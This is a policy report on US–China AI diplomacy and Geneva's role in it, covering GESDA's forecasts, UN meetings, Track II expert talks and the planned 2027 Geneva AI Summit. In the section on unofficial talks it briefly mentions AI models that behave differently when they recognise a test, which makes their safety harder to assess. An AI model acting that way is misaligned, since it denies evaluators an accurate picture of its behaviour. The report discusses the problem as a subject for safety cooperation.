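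The dispute over chips continued. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they developed their own. Export controls had dominated the Geneva talks, but by 2026 the two governments could evidently discuss AI while those controls became stricter.

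### Why the talks did not return to Geneva

Neither government is known to have proposed a neutral venue for the 2026 AI talks, and there is no public record of a Swiss offer to host them. A proposal or offer could still have been made privately, since Switzerland's offer to host the tariff talks became public only around the time those talks began.

The new format left little reason to look for a host, because AI was added to meetings already being held for other purposes. It came up in New York because He Lifeng was there for trade talks before Xi's visit, and in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen because the presidents were meeting there. A separate AI delegation would need a city to meet in, and the negotiators could still choose a third country if both sides agreed, as they had with Geneva in 2025.

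Meeting in each other's capitals also did not seem to embarrass either government. Xi received Trump in Beijing and visited Washington four months later, so neither leader had to do all the travelling.

### How much the talks are worth

Supporters of the new arrangement mostly praise its existence. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in Washington but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. This is a reasonable case for a modest result, since officials have a better chance of preventing a misunderstanding if they know whom to call before an emergency begins.

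The Manila Times found more pomp than substance in Xi's visit, and the gaps in the incident channel support that judgement. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' warnings after Shenzhen that the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could test the détente. Bessent himself told his audience in New York to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

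The sceptics have the stronger argument for now, because a channel without known staff or rules cannot prevent much. But the governments could fix most of this at an ordinary working meeting, without a summit or a settlement over chips. They would need to name a contact on each side, agree on a few examples of a serious incident and send a test message.

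## Swiss digital diplomacy and the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator

While the United States and China started, dropped and resumed talks on AI, Switzerland was building its own institutions for discussing new technologies. In 2019 the Swiss government helped to found the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), which asks scientists what discoveries they expect and passes their answers to diplomats. In 2020 the government adopted a strategy for digital foreign policy. Both gave Geneva more to offer as a host than venues and security, but neither is known to have brought American and Chinese officials together.

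### The digital foreign policy strategy

According to Digital Watch's *The Swiss Digital Foreign Policy Strategy 2021–2024*, the strategy began when parliament asked the government to examine how Switzerland could become a global hub for digital governance (the rules and institutions that deal with the internet and other digital technologies). The Federal Council approved the strategy on 4 November 2020.

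The FDFA's *Strategic framework* divides the policy into four fields: digital governance, prosperity and sustainable development, cybersecurity, and "digital self-determination", or people's control over their own data. On governance, Switzerland wanted to help shape international rules based on existing international law and favoured moderate regulation. Swissinfo (2020) called this part of the plan "digital multilateralism".

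Geneva had a prominent place in Swiss digital diplomacy. In *Promotion of International Geneva and digital self-determination* (2020), the Swiss Federal Council announced that it wanted to strengthen the city's role further. The FDFA's *Coherent foreign policy in the digital space* mentions institutions already based there, including the secretariat of the UN Internet Governance Forum, the particle physics laboratory CERN, and the Geneva Internet Platform, which explains new technologies to diplomats and others.

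Nicolas Zahn, who works on foreign policy and technology at the Swiss Digital Initiative, wrote in Swissinfo that the ambition for a "Digital Geneva" was greater than the political support for it. He also pointed out that bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union and the World Trade Organization already made Geneva important for digital governance, independently of any Swiss strategy.

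The FDFA set up a Digitalisation Division in 2021 to run the strategy and coordinate the other offices involved. Under the arrangement after 2024, a Digital and New Tech Policy Section within the Prosperity and Sustainability Division does this work, according to the FDFA's *Transitional phase and new structure*. The section follows the general Foreign Policy Strategy 2024–27, whose objective 27 covers new technologies and digital governance. The ministry presents the change as a way to connect digital policy with its other work, but it could also be a demotion, since digital policy previously had its own division and strategy.

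The government remains interested in the subject, and in December 2025 it chose "digital host state" as one of three focus themes for 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Council adopts Digital Switzerland Strategy 2026* (2025). The FDFA uses the term to cover both making Geneva a centre of digital governance and protecting the organisations there against cyberattacks. The second aim may matter more to American and Chinese delegations, who would want to be confident that nobody else was listening to their discussions of dangerous AI models.

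The strategy covered the period of the Geneva dialogue, but there is no sign that it brought the delegations there. It mainly concerned multilateral rules, whereas the dialogue was private and bilateral. Its support for multilateral forums was closer to China's position that the UN should lead on AI than to the American position.

### Who founded GESDA and who pays for it

The Federal Council approved GESDA's creation on 20 February 2019, together with the canton and city of Geneva. The decision was part of a package on Switzerland's role as host state, according to the Federal Council's *Federal Council strengthens Switzerland's position as host state* (2019). The Federal Council appointed Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, a former chairman of the food company Nestlé, as president, and Patrick Aebischer, a former president of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), as vice-president.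 The foundation started work that September.

After a three-year pilot phase, the government extended GESDA's mandate to 2032. In *Science diplomacy* (2022), the Swiss Federal Council promised CHF 3 million a year for ten years from 2023, which would cover just under a third of the foundation's basic costs. GESDA therefore planned to spend a little over CHF 9 million a year on these costs, with the canton, the city and other backers paying the rest. The federal contribution is well under 1% of what the FDFA has been spending on International Geneva.

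In the same announcement the government called GESDA "an important global governance player" and said it was helping to make Geneva a hub for science diplomacy. The government had good reason to praise GESDA, since it was a founder of the organisation and was justifying another ten years of funding. The figures it gave were more modest, with more than 500 scientists contributing to one report and more than 900 people attending one conference.

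### How scientists' forecasts reach diplomats

That report was the first *Science Breakthrough Radar*, a survey of expected scientific advances that GESDA updates every year. It listed 216 breakthroughs that might occur within 5, 10 or 25 years, according to FDFA's *GESDA* (2021). The fifth edition, the 2026 Radar, appeared in October 2025. By then 2,390 researchers had contributed to the project, according to GESDA (2025). They came from 89 countries, according to Heilprin's GESDA article *AI in 2026* (2026).

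Each subject starts with an online workshop of two to four hours. An academic chairs it, and experts discuss four parts of their field. GESDA asks them beforehand what breakthroughs may lie ahead, what stands in the way, and when researchers might overcome those obstacles. The participants do not have to agree on the most likely future. GESDA publishes their names but does not attribute remarks to individuals, so they can speak freely. Its writers then draft a short brief, the participants edit it, and the chair approves it. GESDA uses the published briefs in its discussions with diplomats.

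GESDA also surveys a larger number of researchers around the world and turns their answers into a score called Anticipation Potential. The score has four components. Researchers rate how far an advance could change science, and how far it could change people, societies and the planet. They also estimate when it will arrive and how many directions the research could still take. Because GESDA gives equal weight at each stage of the calculation, the formula comes to:

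Anticipation Potential = (impact on science + wider impact + time until arrival + openness) ÷ 4

The third component favours distant technologies. If researchers gave a technology the highest possible ratings for impact and openness but it had already arrived, it would get only three-quarters of the maximum score, on a scale that starts at zero. It would get full marks if they expected it in more than 25 years. GESDA designed the score this way to measure how much room there is to shape a technology rather than how urgent the problem is.

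This makes sense for a foundation that wants diplomats to act early, but it doesn't much help officials planning the US–China incident channel, who need to know what could go wrong soon. The workshops also focus on opportunities rather than risks. China might prefer that approach to the American agenda of 2024, when Chinese delegates reportedly dismissed warnings about runaway AI as academic.

### AI in the 2026 Radar

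GESDA's *Artificial Intelligence* gives forecasts for four areas, including "world models", which allow a system to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions.

| Area | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | More robust models that learn from less data | Models that combine more kinds of information; practical methods of ethical alignment | "Adaptive creativity" in science and the arts |
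| World models and robots | Simple world models in simulations | Better planning; robots that keep learning | Human-like handling of objects, with advanced self-awareness |
| AI for science | Faster discovery in fields with plenty of data, such as genomics | Routine use in some fields | Systems that form and test theories on their own |
| Foundations of AI | Better reasoning about cause and effect; early safety limits built into designs | New approaches that rely less on correlations | Alignment with human values as standard |

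The forecasts about alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, are the most relevant to the US–China talks. They put practical alignment methods ten years away and alignment as a standard feature 25 years away, with AI systems becoming more capable throughout. If this order is right, governments will have to live for years with powerful systems they cannot fully trust. That would be a strong argument for an incident channel, although the forecasts do not include this argument.

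None of the twelve forecasts concerns cyberattacks, yet the White House's renewed interest in talking to Beijing in the spring of 2026 came after an AI model showed skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Generative AI, that model's field, also lost points in the Anticipation Potential score because researchers considered it mature and its effects fairly clear.

GESDA says in its *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* that it is "extraordinarily difficult" to know what will come next in AI, and predicts only that progress is unlikely to continue smoothly along its current path. Marilyne Andersen, GESDA's director general, said in Swissinfo's *Can a science and diplomacy partnership save the world?* (2026) that there was no longer any gap between learning that a technology was coming and its arrival, and so no "safe space" for discussing how to regulate it, "because there is already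 a race going on".

This is a serious concession from the head of an organisation that exists to give diplomats advance notice. Andersen still thought that governments should act on what they knew instead of catching up later. But a 25-year forecast is less useful to them if the technology could arrive within a few years.

The 2026 Radar comes closest to discussing the US–China dispute in its section on geopolitics. It describes science and technology as assets that states guard, use against others or withhold from them, and cites export restrictions on computer chips as an example. China, Brazil and India have started programmes to protect themselves from such measures. GESDA concludes that governments need to keep "spaces for exchange and dialogue" open, partly to contain global threats from new technologies. This advice does not help the US and China decide what to do about chips.

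### The summit and its guests

GESDA presents the Radar each October at a summit in Geneva. In *The Anticipation Summit*, GESDA says the event will take participants "beyond conversation" to experiments, investments and practical results. The opening speakers in 2024 included Alexandre Fasel, the top official in the Swiss foreign ministry, and the head of the UN's Geneva office, according to the programme (GESDA, *2024 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit*, 2024).

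The 2025 summit took place at CERN from 15 to 17 October. GESDA's *2025 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit Impact Report* (2025) reports 90 speakers, more than 40 public sessions and over 1,000 participants, some of them online. GESDA also held ten closed workshops, including one on the use of new technologies as weapons. In role-playing exercises set in 2035 and 2045, participants dealt with quantum breakthroughs and a cyber crisis involving brain implants.

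Americans took part mainly through companies and universities, with speakers listed from Google, IBM, Microsoft, Harvard and Purdue. No listed speaker came from an institution in mainland China, and the nearest was a philosopher from the University of Hong Kong. There were no US or Chinese government officials, although India sent its principal science adviser, Singapore an official from the prime minister's office and Liechtenstein its deputy prime minister. One keynote speaker discussed how other countries might break up the American and Chinese "duopoly" in technology.

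The summit therefore brings officials and private experts together, as Track 1.5 talks do, but largely in public and without the US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most for advanced AI. GESDA live-streamed all the public sessions, which helps with transparency but would discourage an American or Chinese official from trying out a new position. The closed workshops would suit such a conversation better, but the report does not list who attended them.

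The public has shown limited interest. Newspapers and websites published 238 articles about the 2025 summit, twice as many as in the previous year, but two-thirds of the coverage concerned a session with the Turkish philanthropist Güler Sabancı. GESDA published 42 videos, which drew 5,994 views, or about 143 each, and the average viewer watched for less than five minutes. Diplomats do not need a large audience, however, and these figures would not capture useful informal conversations.

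Andersen writes in the report that GESDA's first Radar anticipated conversational AI in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. This is true, but OpenAI had opened its GPT-3 language model to outside developers in 2020, so specialists could already see the technology coming. A more useful test would be whether the Radar led any government to act differently in 2021, and GESDA gives no example of this for AI.

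### The Open Quantum Institute

Quantum computing is an example of how GESDA turns a forecast into a project. Quantum computers use the behaviour of very small particles to solve some problems much faster than ordinary machines could. The first Radar in 2021 grouped them with advanced AI in one of its four themes. GESDA then looked for partners to act on the forecast, and by March 2022 the Swiss government was mentioning a quantum competition that GESDA was planning with XPRIZE, an American foundation that runs technology contests.

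Google's quantum division and GESDA are paying for the competition, in which teams spend three years developing quantum algorithms for problems in fields such as health, energy and climate. GESDA and XPRIZE announced the semi-finalists at the 2025 summit.

Researchers in poorer countries need access to quantum computers to run any algorithms a contest produces. The Open Quantum Institute promotes wider access to these machines and helps develop uses for them that serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. GESDA developed the idea for the institute, CERN hosts it and the Swiss bank UBS supports it.

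CERN was a sensible host for a project about sharing. Fabiola Gianotti, then its director general, told the 2025 summit that CERN's founding convention commits it to open science. The laboratory also already had buildings, an international staff and a reputation among physicists, which a small foundation could not have created quickly.

In 2025 the institute published a report with several intergovernmental organisations on unequal access to quantum computing and the security threats it could bring. GESDA expects the institute to support UNESCO's Global Quantum Initiative, a three-year consultation on how the technology can serve everyone. The institute has achieved respectable results for a young organisation, but what it has provided is research, advice and a place for countries to cooperate. As far as is publicly known, no government has accepted new obligations through it.

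American involvement has come mostly from companies. Google has helped pay for the competition, and a senior Microsoft quantum specialist spoke at the 2025 summit. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has a known role in running the institute, which has no known connection with their official AI talks.

A similar US–China institute for advanced AI would be much harder to set up. The quantum project depends on sharing access to scarce machines. The United States restricts China's access to AI chips and, before the 2024 meeting, ruled out joint research on advanced AI. Switzerland could offer a laboratory but could not overcome the American objection to sharing the technology.

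GESDA's approach may influence Switzerland's own plans for AI more directly. The Federal Council has appointed Gianotti as its delegate for the Geneva AI Summit in June 2027, according to the Federal Office of Communications' announcement *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

### Swiss work in European bodies

Switzerland also deals with AI through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the European Union. The council's AI treaty is known as the Vilnius Convention. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider says that the treaty sets common principles but lets countries put them into practice through their own legal traditions. He hoped that this would allow many countries to join and make their rules compatible, if not identical.

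The convention had not entered into force when he spoke, and he expected governments to need many other agreements. Neither the United States nor China is a member of the Council of Europe, although non-members can join the treaty. The convention is also built on shared principles, whereas the United States and China have mostly avoided discussing values in their talks and have so far agreed to exchange views and warn each other of accidents.

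In January 2026 Switzerland took over the chair of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 participating states include the United States and Russia but not China. One of its priorities was to prepare for the effects of new technologies on security, a goal close to GESDA's own. Heilprin welcomed this as a way of bringing AI into a forum meant to build trust. The priority makes sense for European security, but it could not help Washington and Beijing talk to each other.

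### Influence on the US–China talks

GESDA was almost five years old when the American and Chinese delegations arrived in Geneva in May 2024. No published account of that visit mentions contact with the foundation, and neither government is known to have used its forecasts to prepare. There is even less evidence of a link to the 2026 talks, because trade negotiators led them and held them outside Geneva. The phrase "risks and benefits" in the September 2026 texts fits GESDA's interests, but the two governments had been arguing over that balance since 2023, so the wording need not have come from the foundation.

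Heilprin makes the best case for a slower kind of influence, arguing that countries will work out how to govern AI through repeated practical cooperation rather than a single agreement, and that Switzerland helps by bringing the same experts and diplomats together over several years. The 2024 dialogue lends this some support, since it collapsed after one meeting, before the officials could get used to each other. But repeated meetings only help the people who attend, and GESDA has mostly built its partnerships with countries other than the US and China. It has worked with universities in Singapore, begun a collaboration with Canadian institutions and, in 2026, announced a partnership with South Africa.

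An outside review of the Radar is unlikely to establish whether diplomats use the survey's results, because the announced terms do not include that question. GESDA (2025) appointed a committee of ten to examine the survey's content, methods and presentation, and how well the foundation works with researchers. The members include a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in the United States, but none are from a Chinese institution. GESDA calls the committee independent, though it has also described the chairman, Stephen Toope, as a longstanding partner, and another member is the current president of EPFL, which Aebischer used to lead.

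GESDA's clearest link to Swiss good offices is Fasel. He was Switzerland's special representative for science diplomacy when the government renewed the foundation's mandate in 2022, and he had become state secretary at the foreign ministry by October 2024. He probably knows better than most diplomats what Geneva's scientists could contribute to talks on AI, and his position would allow him to propose such contributions to Washington and Beijing. There is no public evidence that he has done so.

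## United Nations and unofficial meetings on AI in Geneva

Americans and Chinese still meet in Geneva to discuss AI, although their governments are not known to have held bilateral talks on it there since May 2024. Some attend UN conferences with delegates from most other countries, while others meet privately as experts who do not speak for their governments. In 2026 the city hosted a technology summit, talks on autonomous weapons, a conference on AI and security, and the first UN dialogue on governing AI. None of these is known to have led to a separate conversation between American and Chinese officials.

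### AI for Good

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) organises the AI for Good summit to promote uses of AI that help people, especially in poorer countries. Switzerland co-convenes the summit, and about 50 other UN bodies are partners (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The summit also covers technical standards, but it cannot make rules for governments. The 2026 programme, from 7 to 10 July, included the security of AI agents, the testing of models, deepfakes and energy use.

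Americans are prominent at AI for Good mainly through their companies. Shortly before the 2026 summit, the ITU's secretary-general, the president of Rwanda and the head of the software company Salesforce launched an AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, leaders of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues mention no Chinese executives, but their list of members is incomplete. At its first meeting, on 8 July, the commission gave priority to the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, an issue that has little to do with the risks American and Chinese officials discussed in 2024.

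A Chinese proposal at the summit was more relevant to those risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating large AI models. Four months later Bessent said the two governments should exchange best practices for testing advanced models. The ITU could therefore be a useful place for American and Chinese testers to meet. But no American institution is known to have joined the Chinese initiative, and neither government is likely to share its most sensitive tests internationally, such as those for hacking ability.

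### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot be aimed only at soldiers. Its 128 member states include the United States and China. Government experts meet under the treaty in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human involvement. In 2023 the member states extended the group's work, as recorded in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), and the experts spent the next three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. They work by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

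The United States has long maintained that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons, and opposes a new treaty. China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would not cover a weapon that people could still switch off. The two governments' positions are therefore closer than they sound, since a ban on China's terms would let both keep most of what they are developing.

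Many other countries want to go further, and in September 2025, 42 of them said they were ready to start negotiating from the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The UN General Assembly then asked the convention's member states to work towards completing the draft "with a view to future negotiation". The experts' chairman told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

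At a review conference from 16 to 20 November, the member states had to decide what to do next. Russia held up the opening with a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the delegates could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

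Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on Thursday of the same week. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, so they had apparently discussed much the same problem as the delegates in Geneva. They did not need the consent of Russia or any other country. Their understanding was far vaguer than the experts' draft, and neither government has said that it drew on the Geneva work.

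Both governments have also declined to join an international declaration on responsible military AI, separate from the one the United States had led. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* suggests that Washington feared international rules would slow its armed forces and did not want to write them with China. This is one commentator's interpretation, but if it is correct, a better-run conference in Geneva would not change the American position.

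### The UNIDIR conference

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) studies arms control but has no authority to negotiate it. In June 2026 it held its Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in Geneva, where diplomats and researchers discussed how AI affects national security. Participants did not have to agree on a text, which made it easier for Americans and Chinese to appear together.

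R. David Edelman, a former US official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, appeared on stage with Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Neither was speaking for a government. They described an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security in which both take part. Ryan Hass, who also takes part, called their joint appearance "a powerful visual" in the Brookings podcast that he and Edelman recorded at the conference.

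Edelman heard people in the corridors call for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose head addressed the conference. He understood the appeal, but doubted that an international organisation could keep up with a technology already moving too fast for governments. He pointed out that private companies had largely invented AI, while the UN's intergovernmental meetings usually exclude companies. He expected talks between the United States and China to remain the leading talks on AI, because those two countries had the most to gain and lose.

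### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to let governments, companies, researchers and campaigners share experience and look for common approaches. It is the first forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate, according to the ITU. All 193 UN member states could take part in its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, or from more than 170, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

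Before the session, the organisers consulted governments and other groups for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help for countries with little AI capacity as the first priority, whereas most other groups put safety first. This difference probably reflects how unevenly computing power is distributed. A UN scientific panel reported to the session that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

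China's minister of industry and information technology, Li Lecheng, spoke on the first day. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he called the UN the "primary channel" for governing AI and said every country had an equal right to develop and benefit from the technology. He promised help for poorer countries and praised Chinese open-source models for making AI cheaper. He mentioned "unforeseen risk" only briefly, before inviting the delegates to a conference in Shanghai later that month.

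The US speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who was much more junior than Li. She spoke on the second day, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. She said that industry understood the state of AI and government did not, so voluntary cooperation was the only approach to AI security "agile enough" to work. She also offered to share American AI with partner countries. Strickland evidently exceeded the three-minute limit, because her closing invitation to other countries breaks off mid-sentence.

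Li and Strickland were competing for the same audience. Li offered open-source models, and Strickland offered the "full AI stack", meaning everything from chips to applications. Neither mentioned the other's country or the bilateral AI dialogue that China had announced in May.

The sharpest criticism of American policy was indirect. Zambia, speaking for a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building, urged governments not to impose unilateral economic measures that break international law, and to protect the stability of global supply chains. Li had said China would use this group to help others. Zambia did not name the United States or mention chips, but China could easily apply both points to American export controls.

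The session produced a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, but no agreement between governments. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, to coincide with a UN review of digital policy. The General Assembly has not yet provided for a third, so the dialogue may not return to Geneva.

### Washington's objections and Beijing's support

The Biden administration was willing to work through the UN on AI, but the Trump administration has opposed UN-led AI governance from the start. The United States spoke against it at a Security Council debate in September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the UN that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert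 "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025).

Kratsios gave more reasons at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said AI could not lead to a brighter future if "bureaucracies and centralised control" governed its adoption (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He also complained that too many international forums, including the Global Dialogue, maintained "a general atmosphere of fear" (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

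These American objections don't fit the current Global Dialogue well, because it can publish summaries but cannot control anything, and many delegates in July wanted more AI in their countries. The objections make more sense as a warning about what the dialogue could become, since several speakers in July asked for binding rules or a global fund.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in June 2026 that the Trump White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that officials were still talking to allies about coordinating responses to some security threats. The US–China incident channel is compatible with this position because it gives no international body any authority.

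China has wanted the UN to lead on AI since at least the Geneva dialogue of 2024. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, repeated this position at the Global Dialogue. He added that countries should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). The UN suits China because most UN members are developing countries that want affordable technology and a say in the rules. China also gives up little by supporting the UN while it has no power to inspect or restrict Chinese models.

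China has also been building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, which places the headquarters in Shanghai and refers to the purposes of the UN Charter (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman's briefing carried by Webull. At least five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

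The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing, so China could present the new body as a partner of the UN rather than a rival. Experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and one view was that the launch was mostly for show. The organisation is too new for anyone to know whether it will do much.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June 2026. Both governments are gathering partners in their own cities, and either group could draw meetings away from Geneva. But Americans and Chinese can't easily meet in either group, because neither country belongs to the other's.

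### Unofficial talks between experts

The best-documented unofficial channel is the Track II dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run for seven years. Edelman says its members look for possible overlap between the two countries' policies, and that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Members can also spend far longer on a problem than serving officials, who have no time for what he calls "100-hour dialogues" and 50-page studies.

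Edelman and Hass report that both sides fear terrorists or criminals could use AI to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Edelman also found it significant to hear from Beijing that the Chinese government could not keep up with the pace of AI development. Hass describes progress as "jagged", with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing and others that achieve a great deal.

Neither man cites a government decision that the dialogue changed. The omission is notable because both help run the dialogue and have reason to speak well of it. But deniability also makes influence hard to prove, because a government can adopt an idea from Track II without saying where it came from. In June Hass advised the two governments to agree on an agenda before their next official talks and identified AI-assisted cyberattacks as a promising subject. The Washington texts of September included nearly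 identical wording and a channel for AI incidents. This is close to what he recommended, but officials could have reached the same conclusions without him.

Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have no better access to information than officials do. The dialogue also depends on the wider US–China relationship, which Edelman described as one of its main difficulties. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that an official dialogue matters because it shows that China's leaders have approved of engaging on a subject. Experts can prepare ideas without that approval, but they will probably struggle to get them adopted.

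Chan suggested that officials begin with "selective sharing", discussing incidents that are already public before trying to agree on what each side must disclose. Matt Sheehan wanted technical exchanges on models that behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes it harder to find out whether they are safe. Experts could do much of the preparation for both the incident discussions and the technical exchanges. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought the two countries lacked the data for arms control and should start with standards and guidelines.

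Geneva's part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is small. Edelman and Xiao presented its work at the UNIDIR conference, but its regular sessions are not known to have met in the city. Xiao wrote in *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026) that she returned to Geneva in July for AI for Good and "several closed-door policy dialogues" with people from governments, companies and universities. She did not identify the organisers or mention any Americans. She listed export controls on chips among the barriers that divide countries, so the disagreement that dominated the official talks of 2024 also concerns the experts.

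Other unofficial talks took place in Geneva before the governments met there. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from the North American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts, including some from Tsinghua, in the city in July and October 2023. A private mediation organisation, the Shaikh Group, arranged the meetings, and officials in Washington and Beijing knew about them. The second took place weeks before Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to start official talks.

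The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation group based in Geneva, also consulted American, Chinese and other experts on military AI and published a draft code of conduct in 2021. Its work and that of the Shaikh Group suggest that people who arrange discreet talks consider Geneva a convenient base. Because both groups are private, neither example shows that the UN's presence brought Americans and Chinese together.

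### Cuts at the UN

Funding cuts have eliminated more than 2,800 posts at international organisations in Geneva, but the AI meetings have continued. The Global Dialogue, AI for Good and a long-standing UN forum on the information society all took place in the same week of July 2026. The two sessions on autonomous weapons and the review conference also went ahead. The Global Dialogue is moving to New York because of the digital policy review there, and nobody has publicly linked the move to a shortage of money in Geneva.

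The cuts may still matter later. UN bodies are short of staff time, yet a UNESCO official told the Global Dialogue that only 87 of 623 UN projects on AI capacity-building involved more than one UN body. If governments demand savings, overlapping AI programmes would be an obvious place to cut. This would hardly affect a private meeting of two delegations, which needs a room and some security rather than UN staff. It would have more effect on experts such as Xiao and Edelman, who come to Geneva for UN conferences.

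### From conferences to official talks

No public record shows that a UN meeting in Geneva led to bilateral talks on AI. The most plausible case is the Geneva dialogue, which took place in the same month as the 2024 AI for Good summit and after two unofficial meetings in the city. But nobody involved has said that the summit or the unofficial meetings influenced the choice of venue. Diplomats often talk privately at such events, and American and Chinese diplomats may have done so at any of these.

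Part of the difficulty is that the delegates in Geneva do not run the official bilateral talks on AI, which Bessent and He Lifeng lead. Arms control diplomats handle autonomous weapons, and the two governments sent a science adviser and an industry minister to the Global Dialogue. Neither Bessent nor He had a reason to attend.

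## The Geneva AI Summit planned for June 2027

Switzerland itself will run the next big AI conference in Geneva, the Geneva AI Summit, planned for 21 and 22 June 2027. It will be the fifth in a series of government summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. The United States and China have both taken part in the earlier summits, sometimes with much more senior representatives than at the UN meetings of July 2026.

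### How Switzerland became the host

No treaty or organisation decides who holds these summits. The current host has the main say over the next one, and past, present and future hosts cooperate informally, according to *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (UVEK and EDA, 2026). A transparency website published this set of internal papers from the department for environment, transport, energy and communications (DETEC, or UVEK in German) and the FDFA (EDA in German). Albert Rösti, the Federal Council member who heads DETEC, had expressed Swiss interest at Bletchley Park and again in Paris in February 2025.

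On 25 June 2025 the Federal Council decided that it wanted to host the 2027 summit in Geneva. It told the two departments to prepare for it with India, which was to host the next summit, and expected no extra cost to the federal budget (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025).

India was slow to agree. By December the Swiss had received only "certain positive signals" from Delhi, and other countries were also interested. Switzerland co-chaired a working group for the Indian summit, planned a joint event at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and set aside CHF 130,000 for its bid. On 28 January 2026 the Federal Council confirmed its plan and said it had secured the money, but left the final decision to the Delhi summit (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president for 2026, announced in New Delhi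 on 19 February that Geneva would host the 2027 summit.

The two departments told the Federal Council that Switzerland should bid in order to showcase its AI research and encourage Swiss companies to use the technology. They also worried about Geneva, because UN headquarters was trying to move parts of digital policy, including AI governance, to New York, and governments in the Gulf and Europe were trying to attract international organisations.

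The departments also cited rivalry between the great powers in their argument. They said US export controls on chips could divide the world further, and thought Switzerland could help as a "bridge-builder". But they proposed a global summit, not a new round of US–China talks.

### A modest summit

The venue is Palexpo, the exhibition centre where the UN held its Global Dialogue in July 2026. Rösti announced the summit's dates at that meeting. The Swiss chose the same week as AI for Good so that the two events could share costs and guests. They expect more than 10,000 people over the week, but only about 2,200 at the invitation-based main summit.

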